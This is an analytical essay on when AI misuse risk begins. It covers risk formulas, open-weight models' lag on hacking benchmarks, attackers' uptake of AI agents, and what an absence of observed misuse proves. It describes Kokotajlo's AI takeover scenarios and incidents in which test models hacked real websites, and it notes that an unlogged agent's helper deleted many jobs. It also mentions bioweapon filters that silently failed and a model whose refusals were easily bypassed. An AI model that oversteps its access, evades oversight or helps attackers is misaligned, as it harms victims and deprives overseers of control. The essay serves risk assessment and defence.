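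where *A* is the number of actors with access, *u* is attempts per actor per month, *s* is the chance of success and *L* is the loss. The integral sign just means adding up over time.

The number *u* is an average over everyone with access, including the great majority who would never attack anybody. It is also an expectation, so it can be above zero in a month without attacks, just as a driver runs some risk of a crash on days without one. The formula gives the total risk from a certain kind of attack. To find the risk a model adds, an analyst must calculate this total with and without the model and take the difference.

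In the example, the March release by itself changes only *A*, which goes from a few hundred staff and security researchers to perhaps a million people. The attacks in October and November are evidence that *u* and *s* have risen, and both had probably been rising all summer as the criminals learned to get working exploits out of the model. The attacks may raise them further if other gangs copy the method. The numbers can also fall. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, *A* dropped to zero for outside users of that model until access resumed. When a hospital repairs its software, *s* drops for attacks on that hospital.

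The formula still has a starting point, because the product is zero until *A*, *u* and *s* are all positive. That is roughly when the capability first becomes available to a plausible actor. People who think of risk as a rate can accept this date, but they don't think it matters much, because a rate just above zero is hardly different from zero.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. It uses almost the same four factors as the formula above, but counts the actors who would attempt an attack instead of everyone with access. For seven of the nine, the estimated total risk was higher when attackers used the AI of late 2025 than when they used none. No single factor explained the increase, so someone who tracked only the number of people with access would have missed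 a lot of it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet. Their nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that an attack would succeed.

If a catastrophe can happen only once, the sum of its monthly risks needs a small correction to give its probability. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan defines the hazard rate as the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened already. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^−0.12, or about 11%, because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened. The expected loss is that probability times *L*. The correction is negligible when the probability is tiny.

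*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as the world remains vulnerable, from step risks, which spike around a single event. The chance of an asteroid strike is a state risk, and the creation of the first superintelligent AI would be a step risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models both. In Gan's analysis, state risk grows every month because a model in use can repeatedly be misused or act against its developers' intentions, while step risk comes from training a stronger model, regardless of the pace. Gan is concerned with loss of human control, but the distinction is also useful for misuse. Criminal use of a released model is mostly a state risk, so how long people have had the model matters at least as much as the day they got it. The Hugging Face break-in looks more like a step risk,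 since it involved a new model.

A regulator could limit the rate of risk without deciding when the risk began. Gan discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may cause, for example at 1% a month. Outside assessors would judge whether a company was under the cap. They would need a good estimate of the rate, which is harder to get than a release date.

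### Many small harms

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model helps criminals commit a kind of fraud that costs $10,000 each time. For a year after the model's release, only a few people know how to do it, and they commit 10 successful frauds a month. Then someone starts selling an easy tool, and the number jumps to 10,000 a month.

The first year's losses come to 10 × 12 × $10,000, or $1.2 million. After the jump, criminals take $100 million every month. By the end of the second year, losses total just over $1.2 billion, 99.9% of it after uptake.

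First availability is a poor summary of this risk. First practical use is no better, because the first fraud happened within weeks of the release. The useful date is the start of routine use, a year later. An analyst who announced in the first month that the risk had begun would be right, but a bank that responded by spending heavily on defences might spend far more than the year's losses.

The answer depends on how steeply use rises. If the early criminals had committed 1,000 frauds a month instead of 10, the first year would account for about 9% of the two-year total. At 5,000 a month, it would account for a third, and ignoring that year would be hard to justify.

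It also depends on the choice of *T*. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) argue that developers should count the costs of misuse over only about 6 to 12 months when deciding which capabilities call for extra precautions. They estimate that open-weight models are about six months behind the leading ones, and attackers can switch to open-weight models once these catch up. In the fraud example, if an equally good open-weight model appeared after a year, much of the $1.2 billion might have been lost anyway. The original model would then have added little more than the $1.2 million.

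### One catastrophe

Now suppose, again with invented figures, that a model could help someone start an epidemic that kills 10 million people. A million people have access to the model. Together they make one serious attempt every hundred months on average, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore 0.01% a month, or about 0.12% in the first year. Multiplying that by 10 million deaths gives about 12,000 expected deaths for the year.

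Almost certainly nobody will die in that year, and there is an 89% chance that nobody will try. The 12,000 is an average over all possible outcomes, including the rare ones in which millions of people die.

Nobody can measure a monthly chance of one in 10,000, so it is worth seeing what happens when it changes:

| Chance per month | Chance over 12 months | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0012% | 120 |
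| 0.001% | 0.012% | 1,200 |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 12,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 119,000 |
| 1% | 11.4% | 1.1 million |

The expected number of deaths is roughly proportional to the guessed chance. Someone who thinks the chance is a hundred times smaller will expect 120 deaths, which is still serious but might not justify keeping a very useful model from a million people. The example supports first availability only if a plausible actor is among the million, because otherwise the chance is zero.

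Most of the risk of a catastrophe can come after people have seen the capability in use. Suppose a failed attempt makes the news after a year and inspires imitators, and the monthly chance of a catastrophe rises a thousandfold to 10%, as steep a rise as in the fraud example. The chance of a catastrophe in the second year is then about 72%, and the first year accounts for well under 1% of the total risk, a proportion similar to that in the fraud example.

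A country can reasonably accept losing $1.2 million to fraud while its banks find out how the scheme works, but it can't accept 12,000 expected deaths while it waits to learn more. It may also learn nothing by waiting if no smaller harm comes first. For a catastrophe of this kind, first availability to a plausible actor is the better summary of when the capability starts to add risk, even though the estimate behind it is much less reliable.

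Many real dangers fall between the two examples. One is worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. Halstead and Righetti count two worms since 2009 that damaged data and cost at least $1 billion each, WannaCry (about $1 billion) and NotPetya (about $10 billion). Averaged over 2009 to 2025, the expected damage from such worms was on the order of $1 billion a year, but all the actual damage came in 2017. Because worms spread exponentially, a few of the largest are likely to cause most of the harm.

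Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. They asked respondents to assume that there were open-weight models, without safeguards, that would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the sort of exploit behind WannaCry in three months of full-time work. Under that assumption, the median expert's probability of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 rose 3.5-fold, to 41%, and the median superforecaster's tripled, to 15%.

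The respondents had to assume only that the capability was available, not that any attacker had used it. The survey was small, with 17 to 21 people in each round, and took place before Mythos Preview came out, so the percentages are rough. It is still decent evidence that availability alone can greatly raise the rate. Because of the three months of work, no hacker would have finished an exploit on the day of release, so the added risk would presumably start low and climb over the first few months.

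### Where multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying four numbers is easy, but it somewhat oversimplifies the risk. A commenter on SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a shorter account of the method that Murray and colleagues use, objected that the factors would affect one another. If a type of attack is very profitable, the number of attempts may rise sharply. If losses get bad enough, companies will spend more on defence and the chance of success will fall. The commenter suspected that asking experts directly about total damage would work better.

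SaferAI's team replied that narrow questions are easier for experts to answer and let people who disagree see exactly where they disagree. They accepted that treating the factors as independent is a limitation. They could model the connections between factors, but would have to ask the experts for even more estimates, which might be poor. Their models also hold defences constant, although attackers and defenders may adopt AI at different speeds.

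The commenter's first point strengthens the case for dating small harms from uptake, since profits from early attacks can cause the jump. The second is a reason to think the jump may not last. In the fraud example, banks would be unlikely to lose $100 million a month for a year without changing their checks. If they cut the frauds to 100 a month after three months, the two-year total would be about $310 million, and nearly all of it would still come after uptake.

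Small harms can also add up to more damage than they cause directly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which many lesser disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse. A break-in that costs one hospital $1 million might also make the next epidemic deadlier. The formula leaves this out if *L* includes only the $1 million, and an analyst who waited for routine use would start counting too late. How often minor harms accumulate this way is very uncertain, and societies also learn from them.

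### The point of no return

An insurer can set a premium from a rate, but people who want to prevent a harm also need to know how long they have. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) discusses the most extreme case, AI systems taking control of the world. Kokotajlo thinks the date to predict is the "point of no return", when the people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much. This could be years before any AI governs anyone. Kokotajlo was thinking of career plans, since someone who spends years on training may finish before the takeover and still be too late to help.

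Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a company has an unreleased superhuman AI agent, and nobody knows how to make such an agent safe. Competitors will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. AI conquest might take years, but Kokotajlo considers it "game over" already. In the second, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and are improving faster than anyone can make them safe, and they earn so much money that slowing them down is politically impossible. In the third, AI that is good at persuasion and not much else has made public debate so tribal that no government or AI company will take the risk seriously.

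The post also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on extinction and the collapse of civilisation. Ord points out that the effects of climate change come after a long delay, so the world could pass a point of no return well before the worst of the damage. He recommends concentrating on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the disaster.

One reader objected that there probably is no such point, because people lose influence gradually and for many reasons. The reader also complained that the phrase sounds like a fact about the world, when the date depends on what people are able to do. For example, a net can catch a falling ball only if the ball isn't moving too fast. A net that can stop a ball moving at 49 metres per second is useful for the first five seconds of the fall, and one that can handle twice that speed is useful for ten. We can't say when it becomes too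 late to catch the ball without saying which net we have.

Kokotajlo had anticipated part of this objection. He ties the date to a particular group, people who work on reducing AI risk, and allows that they might lose control over several years or might already have begun to lose it. But this comes in the last paragraph of a post that is otherwise about finding a date. The objection seems right for the second and third examples, because it is hard to imagine anyone naming the week in which politics became hopeless.

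In the epidemic example, the opportunity to prevent harm shrinks gradually. Suppose a government could halve the monthly chance of the catastrophe with stricter checks on laboratory supplies, and the checks take three months to set up. If the chance is 0.01% a month, halving it prevents about 500 expected deaths for each month the checks are in force. Over two years, a government that starts at once prevents about 10,500 expected deaths, and one that starts after a year prevents about 4,500. Each month of delay adds about 500 expected deaths, and no month is the last chance to act until the two years are nearly over.

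### Open weights and other deadlines

Publishing a model's weights is the most abrupt form of the access ratchet, and it comes much closer to a true point of no return. Suppose the company in the example also posted its weights online on June 1. On May 31 it could still have closed accounts, tightened its filters or shut down the whole service. Once the weights were posted, none of these steps would affect anyone who had downloaded a copy. Halstead and Righetti note that a developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but the old versions "cannot easily be unpublished".

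Even so, June 1 is the last chance only for measures that lower *A* by limiting access. Other people can still lower *s* by repairing software, sometimes quickly. According to figures that Halstead and Righetti cite, when Microsoft released a patch for its Exchange email servers during a wave of attacks in 2021, 80% of servers had it within 10 days and more than 92% within 23. Most repairs are slower. For serious flaws that professional testers find in companies' systems, Halstead and Righetti cite a median repair time of 37 days in 2025, down from 112 in 2017.

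Dating the risk from the upload also overstates how much the company could have achieved by holding back. If a rival was going to post an equally capable model six months later, keeping the weights private would have delayed the capability's release by about six months. That delay could have helped hospitals a lot if they used it to repair their systems, but not much otherwise.

The last chance to act is therefore a poor marker of when a danger starts. An asteroid too large for anyone to deflect would be dangerous even though there was never a last chance to stop it. In the example, the hospital's risk doesn't change just because a deadline passes. The risk from criminals may have begun in March, when they got access, and it continues after June 1, probably at a higher rate.

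The deadline for preventing a harm can fall before or after the date the danger begins. In the original version of the example, the company keeps the weights and the criminals break into the hospital on, say, November 1. The company could have stopped them by closing their account as late as October 31, nearly eight months after the public release. A hospital that takes 37 days to fix a serious flaw would have had to start by September 25. If it needed a year to replace old equipment that it couldn't repair, it would have had to start the previous November, two months before the company's testers found that the model could write exploits.

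## How soon cyberattackers take up a new capability

How much warning a hospital gets depends on how long criminals take to start using a new capability. They first need access without working safeguards (the access delay), which for the most advanced hacking skills usually means waiting until an open-weight model catches up with a restricted one. They then need time to learn to use the capability in real attacks (the uptake delay). The evidence on the access delay is fairly good because researchers can measure it by testing models. The evidence on uptake is much patchier and comes mostly from victims and from companies that catch attackers using their models.

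### How far open-weight models trail

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The paper compares two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks that tested skills such as cryptography, finding flaws in software and attacking websites. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight normally need at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

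AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack through many steps without help. The main range has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and wasn't among the best hacking models even then. Overall, AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

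The open-weight models were also much cheaper. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. A criminal with thousands of targets might well accept a model that is five months behind to save nearly 98%. V4-Pro's safeguards occasionally led it to refuse a task, but AISI had little trouble getting it to comply.

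The ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company, since no defenders are trying to stop the attack and setting off an alarm has no consequences. But AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' full abilities, so it probably underestimates them slightly. More importantly, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro only matched closed models from February or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed, and AISI cautions that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of the 32-step attack on average. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

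CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre and the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached a similar answer. It rated the model's hacking ability as similar to Opus 4.6's, a lag of four months. In its full assessment, CAISI described GLM-5.2 as still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2 didn't lead the open-weight models for long. CAISI later found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was better at writing exploits, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, with the weights to follow two weeks later.

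How far GLM-5.3 lags behind the best closed models depends on the test. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts it 6 to 7 months behind on an index of hacking ability. The gap looks smaller in Anthropic's tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on a test called ExploitBench, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Counting from Mythos Preview's release to partners in April, the open-weight lag on this measure was under five months.

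Both estimates can be right, because ExploitBench covers flaws in a single component of the Chrome browser, and a model can be good at that and weaker elsewhere. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench placed GLM-5.3 behind only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies also had some reason to stress how capable the model was, since Z.ai was selling it and Anthropic was warning about a competitor's release of open weights. Epoch AI's longer estimate is probably the safer one for hacking in general, but the shorter one matters more to anyone worried about exploits.

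The *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the US National Security Agency published on June 22, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". CyberScoop took this to mean that hacking ability like that of Fable 5 would be broadly available within the year, and noted that the agencies cited no secret evidence. The forecast has held up well on access, since Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 less than eight weeks after the statement. The agencies also wrote that adversaries were already using AI to move faster, but they gave no examples.

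### Three tests on Firefox

Tests on the Firefox browser show roughly how one ability moved from closed models to an open-weight one. On March 6, 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks and written an exploit for one of them, which worked only in a test setting (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Finding the flaws was already a practical use of the model, though for defence, because Anthropic was working with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

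By June, Mythos Preview could do much more. Anthropic reports that when it gave the model 18 recent Firefox security patches, which show where the software used to be weak, the model built eight working exploits without human help. Such exploits threaten anyone who hasn't installed the patches. Anthropic's public models could also build exploits when the company turned off their safeguards, but fewer. On Windows, Mythos Preview produced its first demonstration of an attack within 31 minutes, and its slowest full exploit took 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

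On October 29, Epoch AI published a similar test of GLM-5.3, a model that anyone could by then download. Mozilla publishes repairs in Firefox's public code before users receive them in an update, and Epoch AI tested whether an attacker could exploit a flaw before the update arrived. iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox releases from September 17 to October 26, taking 12 to 48 hours each time. Epoch AI estimated that each exploit cost about $1,000. A victim would only have had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the victim's computer.

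The six-out-of-six result is weaker evidence than it looks because the successes were not independent. According to iXBT, the model relied each time on the same previously unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's main layer of protection, and Mozilla closed that flaw in its October 27 release after Epoch AI reported it. The result therefore doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 could break the next release. The same approach failed against Chrome after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000. Still, the model had to find the unpublished flaw as well as read the published repairs, which is harder than working from the repairs alone.

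The test also covers only part of an attack. A criminal would still have to choose victims, get them to visit the page, avoid detection and make money from the stolen files. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* also points out that the researchers worked in a specially prepared environment and that an ordinary user might not be able to repeat the result. But $1,000 is not much of a barrier to an organised group, and some exploits may cost far less. Kumari reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

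### What attackers did with older models

In October 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had yet to face an attack initiated by AI, according to Tech Digest's *Serious cyberattacks increase 50% in past year, UK security agency says* (2025). A month later, Anthropic documented a campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into targets around the world. According to Anthropic's summary, reprinted by IT-Online, the model ran commands, exploited flaws, stole passwords and made tactical decisions, while people stepped in at only a few key moments.

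The summary mainly covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic rated 33% of the attackers as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. About two-thirds used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 used it to move around inside a network they had already entered, which takes more skill. But over the year, attackers shifted from phishing towards work inside the victim's systems. Even the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average, compared with 20 for the most skilled.

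The rise from 33% to 56% is decent evidence that attackers were learning to do more with AI, but it isn't a good measure of how fast. The 832 accounts are only the banned ones that Anthropic had enough detail about. If the company got better at catching serious attackers during the year, the share would have risen even if attackers hadn't changed what they were doing.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers in its hacking cases all used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. The report's only case involving a model of that class was distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers.

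The same report gives the best available evidence on how quickly a method spreads among attackers. Anthropic writes that in November 2025 it documented a state's use of AI agents to carry out most of an attack, and that this method had since reached every class of attacker it investigated. Free software such as PentAGI supplies much of what an attacker would otherwise have to build. By spring 2026, about half a year later or perhaps less, a lone French-speaking activist was running AI agents against European political parties and media, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist paid nothing, because the agents ran on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

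The activist also used Claude to build an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites. The exploit worked on at least four sites. This is one of the earliest confirmed attacks with an AI-built exploit for an undocumented flaw, though there may well have been earlier ones. Anthropic's report dates it only to "the spring of 2026". If exploits for flaws that defenders already knew about also count, the first such attack may date back to the campaign of November 2025.

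Another group in the report, made up of Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates, set up Claude to look for flaws in network and security equipment around the clock. One of its workflows found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. The group produced working exploits for several kinds of equipment and tried to break into the same kinds of equipment at government organisations.

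Anthropic nevertheless concludes that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. This fits the WordPress case, where the flaw was new but breaking into a website through a bug is an old technique, and generally much easier than breaking through a modern browser's defences. Attackers didn't need Mythos Preview for any of these operations.

In an earlier forecast, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI hacking in the near term, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. Other groups did adapt such models, but Anthropic found that this gave them many of the abilities of state attackers.

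### The rise in autumn 2026

On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the attackers combined security-testing software with cheap open models or with closed models they accessed through illegal resellers. Some victims lost services, and others had intruders in their systems.

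These attacks were technically simple. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the agents tried weak passwords and looked for badly protected connections between systems. They didn't use new flaws, or even known flaws that the victims had failed to repair. Attacks had become faster, because an agent could find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years. The rise in attacks coincided with the appearance of free attack tools such as Artex and Cairn.

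The free tools, along with open models that had been good enough for some time, are a more convincing explanation for the rise than GLM-5.3. Its weights were due at the end of August, which fits the timing, but guessing passwords doesn't require a model that can break into Firefox.

The increase was much steeper in Japan. Companies reported fewer than 200 data breaches a month until June, then 212 in July, 235 in August and 303 in September, according to Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*. In the first 16 days of October they reported 830, or about 52 a day, compared with 10 in September. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* says many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers with AI tools, which is rather weak evidence about the cause.

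A Japanese research firm counted 193 incidents in October, 138% more than in September, according to TRT Haber's *Japon şirketlerine yönelik veri ihlalleri artış gösteriyor*. Attacks probably rose less than reports did, because a break-in at one cloud provider can oblige many of its customers to report. An analyst quoted in the article estimated that Japan had about half as many cases per person as the United States from January to September, but 43% more than the United States in October. People everywhere can download the same models, so AI alone can't explain why Japan overtook the United States in a month. Perhaps some groups turned their attention to Japan, or Japanese companies had more of the weaknesses that the new tools are used to find.

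Quinn's *UK Facing 4 Major Cyber-Attacks Each Week, Warns NCSC* reports that Britain's NCSC dealt with 429 incidents in the 12 months to August 2025, 204 of them nationally significant. In the next 12 months it supported victims in 337 incidents, only 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Unless the NCSC changed how it classifies incidents, serious attacks became much rarer in the same year that AI hacking ability jumped and open-weight models began to catch up.

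### Lining up the dates

Two abilities have enough evidence for a rough comparison:

| Ability | Closed models | Open-weight models | Use in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out most of an attack with little human help | By November 2025 | June 2026 (GLM-5.2) | State group by November 2025, lone activist by spring 2026, marked rise in Britain from September 2026 |
| Writing exploits at about the level of Mythos Preview | April 2026, for chosen partners | August 2026 (GLM-5.3) | None in the reports by Anthropic and the NCSC |

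Mostly automated attacks began to rise in Britain about three months after GLM-5.2 came out and at least ten months after closed models could carry them out. This comparison is rough because AISI's cyber ranges test harder skills than most of the autumn attackers needed.

Late detection can make attackers seem slower to take up a capability than they were. The activist attacked in spring, but Anthropic published the case in September. The NCSC announced the autumn rise nearly three months after it began. By contrast, ORF Middle East recounts that OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face five days after it happened, but OpenAI was running the agents itself.

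Anthropic's figures also cover only people who use its models. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that analysed the study of banned accounts, suspects that the most skilled attackers choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. There is some evidence of attacks outside that monitoring. According to Axios, the security company Dream found in August 2026 that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

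Anthropic had restricted both Fable and Mythos, so the lack of hacking cases with them doesn't mean that criminals weren't interested. In one case in the September report, a Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, attacking about 30 AI companies in four days, and failed every time. At least for this person, lack of access caused the delay.

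Other attackers may have had no use for a stronger model. In June 2026, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* described an attacker who gave vague instructions to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and let them fill in the rest, including the exploit code. By then, according to the newsletter, a model running on the attacker's own computer could have done the same. If old models are enough for ordinary break-ins, a long delay before anyone uses a new one is partly a sign that it adds little to that kind of crime. Similarly, Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that the NCSC, in its 2026 annual report, expects attackers to use AI more for extending existing tactics than for finding new flaws.

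This gives some support to the first-use view. Attacks in Britain rose when free tools made AI hacking convenient, and the attackers used techniques that older models could already manage. An analyst who tracked only the best model's test scores would have expected a different kind of trouble, and would have expected it in April.

Cyberattackers have not shown the slow adoption that would favour dating the risk from first use. A lone activist copied a state's hacking method in about half a year. If Britain had a three-month delay between availability and use, that was enough time for the median company to fix a serious flaw, but not for a hospital to replace old equipment. An organisation that waited for the NCSC's report in late November would have had no warning. The release of a capable open-weight model is therefore the more useful date for planning defences, even though it comes somewhat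 before the harm begins.

It is too soon to judge how quickly attackers will take up exploits at the level of Mythos Preview. If criminals took as long to use GLM-5.3 as they seem to have taken with GLM-5.2, the first attacks would come between mid-November and mid-December 2026, and investigators might not report them until spring 2027. This estimate rests on only one earlier case, and breaking into a browser is harder than guessing passwords, so the first attacks could come much later.

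## What the absence of observed misuse shows

Neither Anthropic nor Britain's NCSC has reported a criminal attack that used exploits as good as those of Mythos Preview, although GLM-5.3 has been free to download since the autumn. How strongly this suggests that GLM-5.3 has added no risk so far depends on how often the harm would happen if the danger were real, and on whether anyone would notice it. The same applies to biological weapons, where people also infer a lack of risk from a lack of observed misuse, and where the harm could be far greater.

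### The rule of three

If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its chance per trial is at most about 3/*n*. If the chance per trial is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without the event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

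If attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, each month can be treated as a trial. Suppose there has been no biological attack with an AI model's help in the 19 months since May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with special filters against biological weapons. The upper bound is then 3/19, or 0.16 attacks a month, so the absence of attacks is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9 a year.

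The bound means only that 19 months without an observed attack would be surprising if the true rate were above 1.9 a year. It doesn't make two attacks a year likely. Biological attacks were very rare before AI, which is a good reason to think the true rate is much lower than 1.9. But that evidence comes from decades of history, and the 19 months add almost nothing to it.

The rule is close to useless for very rare events. In the invented example of the epidemic, the chance of a catastrophe was 0.01% a month. Establishing that the monthly chance was no higher than that, solely from the absence of catastrophes, would take 30,000 months, or 2,500 years. Absence is stronger evidence when events are expected to be frequent. If a bank expects a new model to cause 100 frauds a month and detects none in a month, then almost certainly either its expectation was wrong or its fraud detection is broken.

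The assumption of a steady rate also makes the absence of attacks look more reassuring than it is, because attackers need time to prepare. Someone who began a biological project when the models came out might still be working on it. If such projects take a year, only the last seven of the 19 months could have produced an attack, and the bound rises to 3/7 a month, or about five a year.

### Misuse that nobody notices

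The calculation so far assumes that investigators notice every attack. If they notice only a fraction *d* of attacks, the upper bound on the true rate after *T* months without an observed attack becomes 3/(*d* × *T*) attacks per month. Nineteen such months are compatible with up to 3.8 attacks a year if investigators notice half of them, and up to 19 attacks a year if they notice one in ten.

A large epidemic would almost certainly be noticed, but investigators might never learn that a person had caused it, let alone that the person had used AI. A company can miss smaller incidents even when it holds all the records. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recalls that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

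Even that search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August 2026 while gathering material for METR. Anthropic (2026) found a fourth incident in them, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four incidents. A count of zero or three incidents is much stronger evidence after a search that broad than before it.

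Sometimes there are no records to search. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) retells a case in which an Anthropic employee, whose use of AI the company wasn't logging, gave an agent an open-ended task on sensitive computers. One of the agent's helpers deleted many jobs, and people found out only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record to check. If the agent had only copied some files, probably no one would have noticed.

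### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) provides the best-documented test of what an absence of observed misuse shows. Anthropic uses classifiers, automatic filters meant to block conversations in which a model helps someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these filters failed to run on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with the filters, until April 2026.

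About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of the vendors had no screening that would have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers never received the conversations that the filters would have flagged.

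For these 50,000 people, first availability without filters was therefore in May 2025. Anthropic found out about a year later.

The company then checked for past misuse by having a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent on the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises, and 62 from neither. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

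This is fairly good evidence that no contractor outside the red-teaming work openly asked for help with a weapon, but it is weaker evidence about the red-teamers. The Next Web points to a footnote in which Anthropic admits that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Misuse would also be hardest to spot in that role, because red-teamers are paid to ask models for dangerous information.

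The sample of 30 is too small to rule out misuse. If staff found nothing concerning in 30 of the 378 transcripts, then by the rule of three, up to a tenth of the total could still be concerning. Correcting for the small total lowers that limit to about 35 transcripts. A transcript also may not show whether the user was testing the model or wanted the answer.

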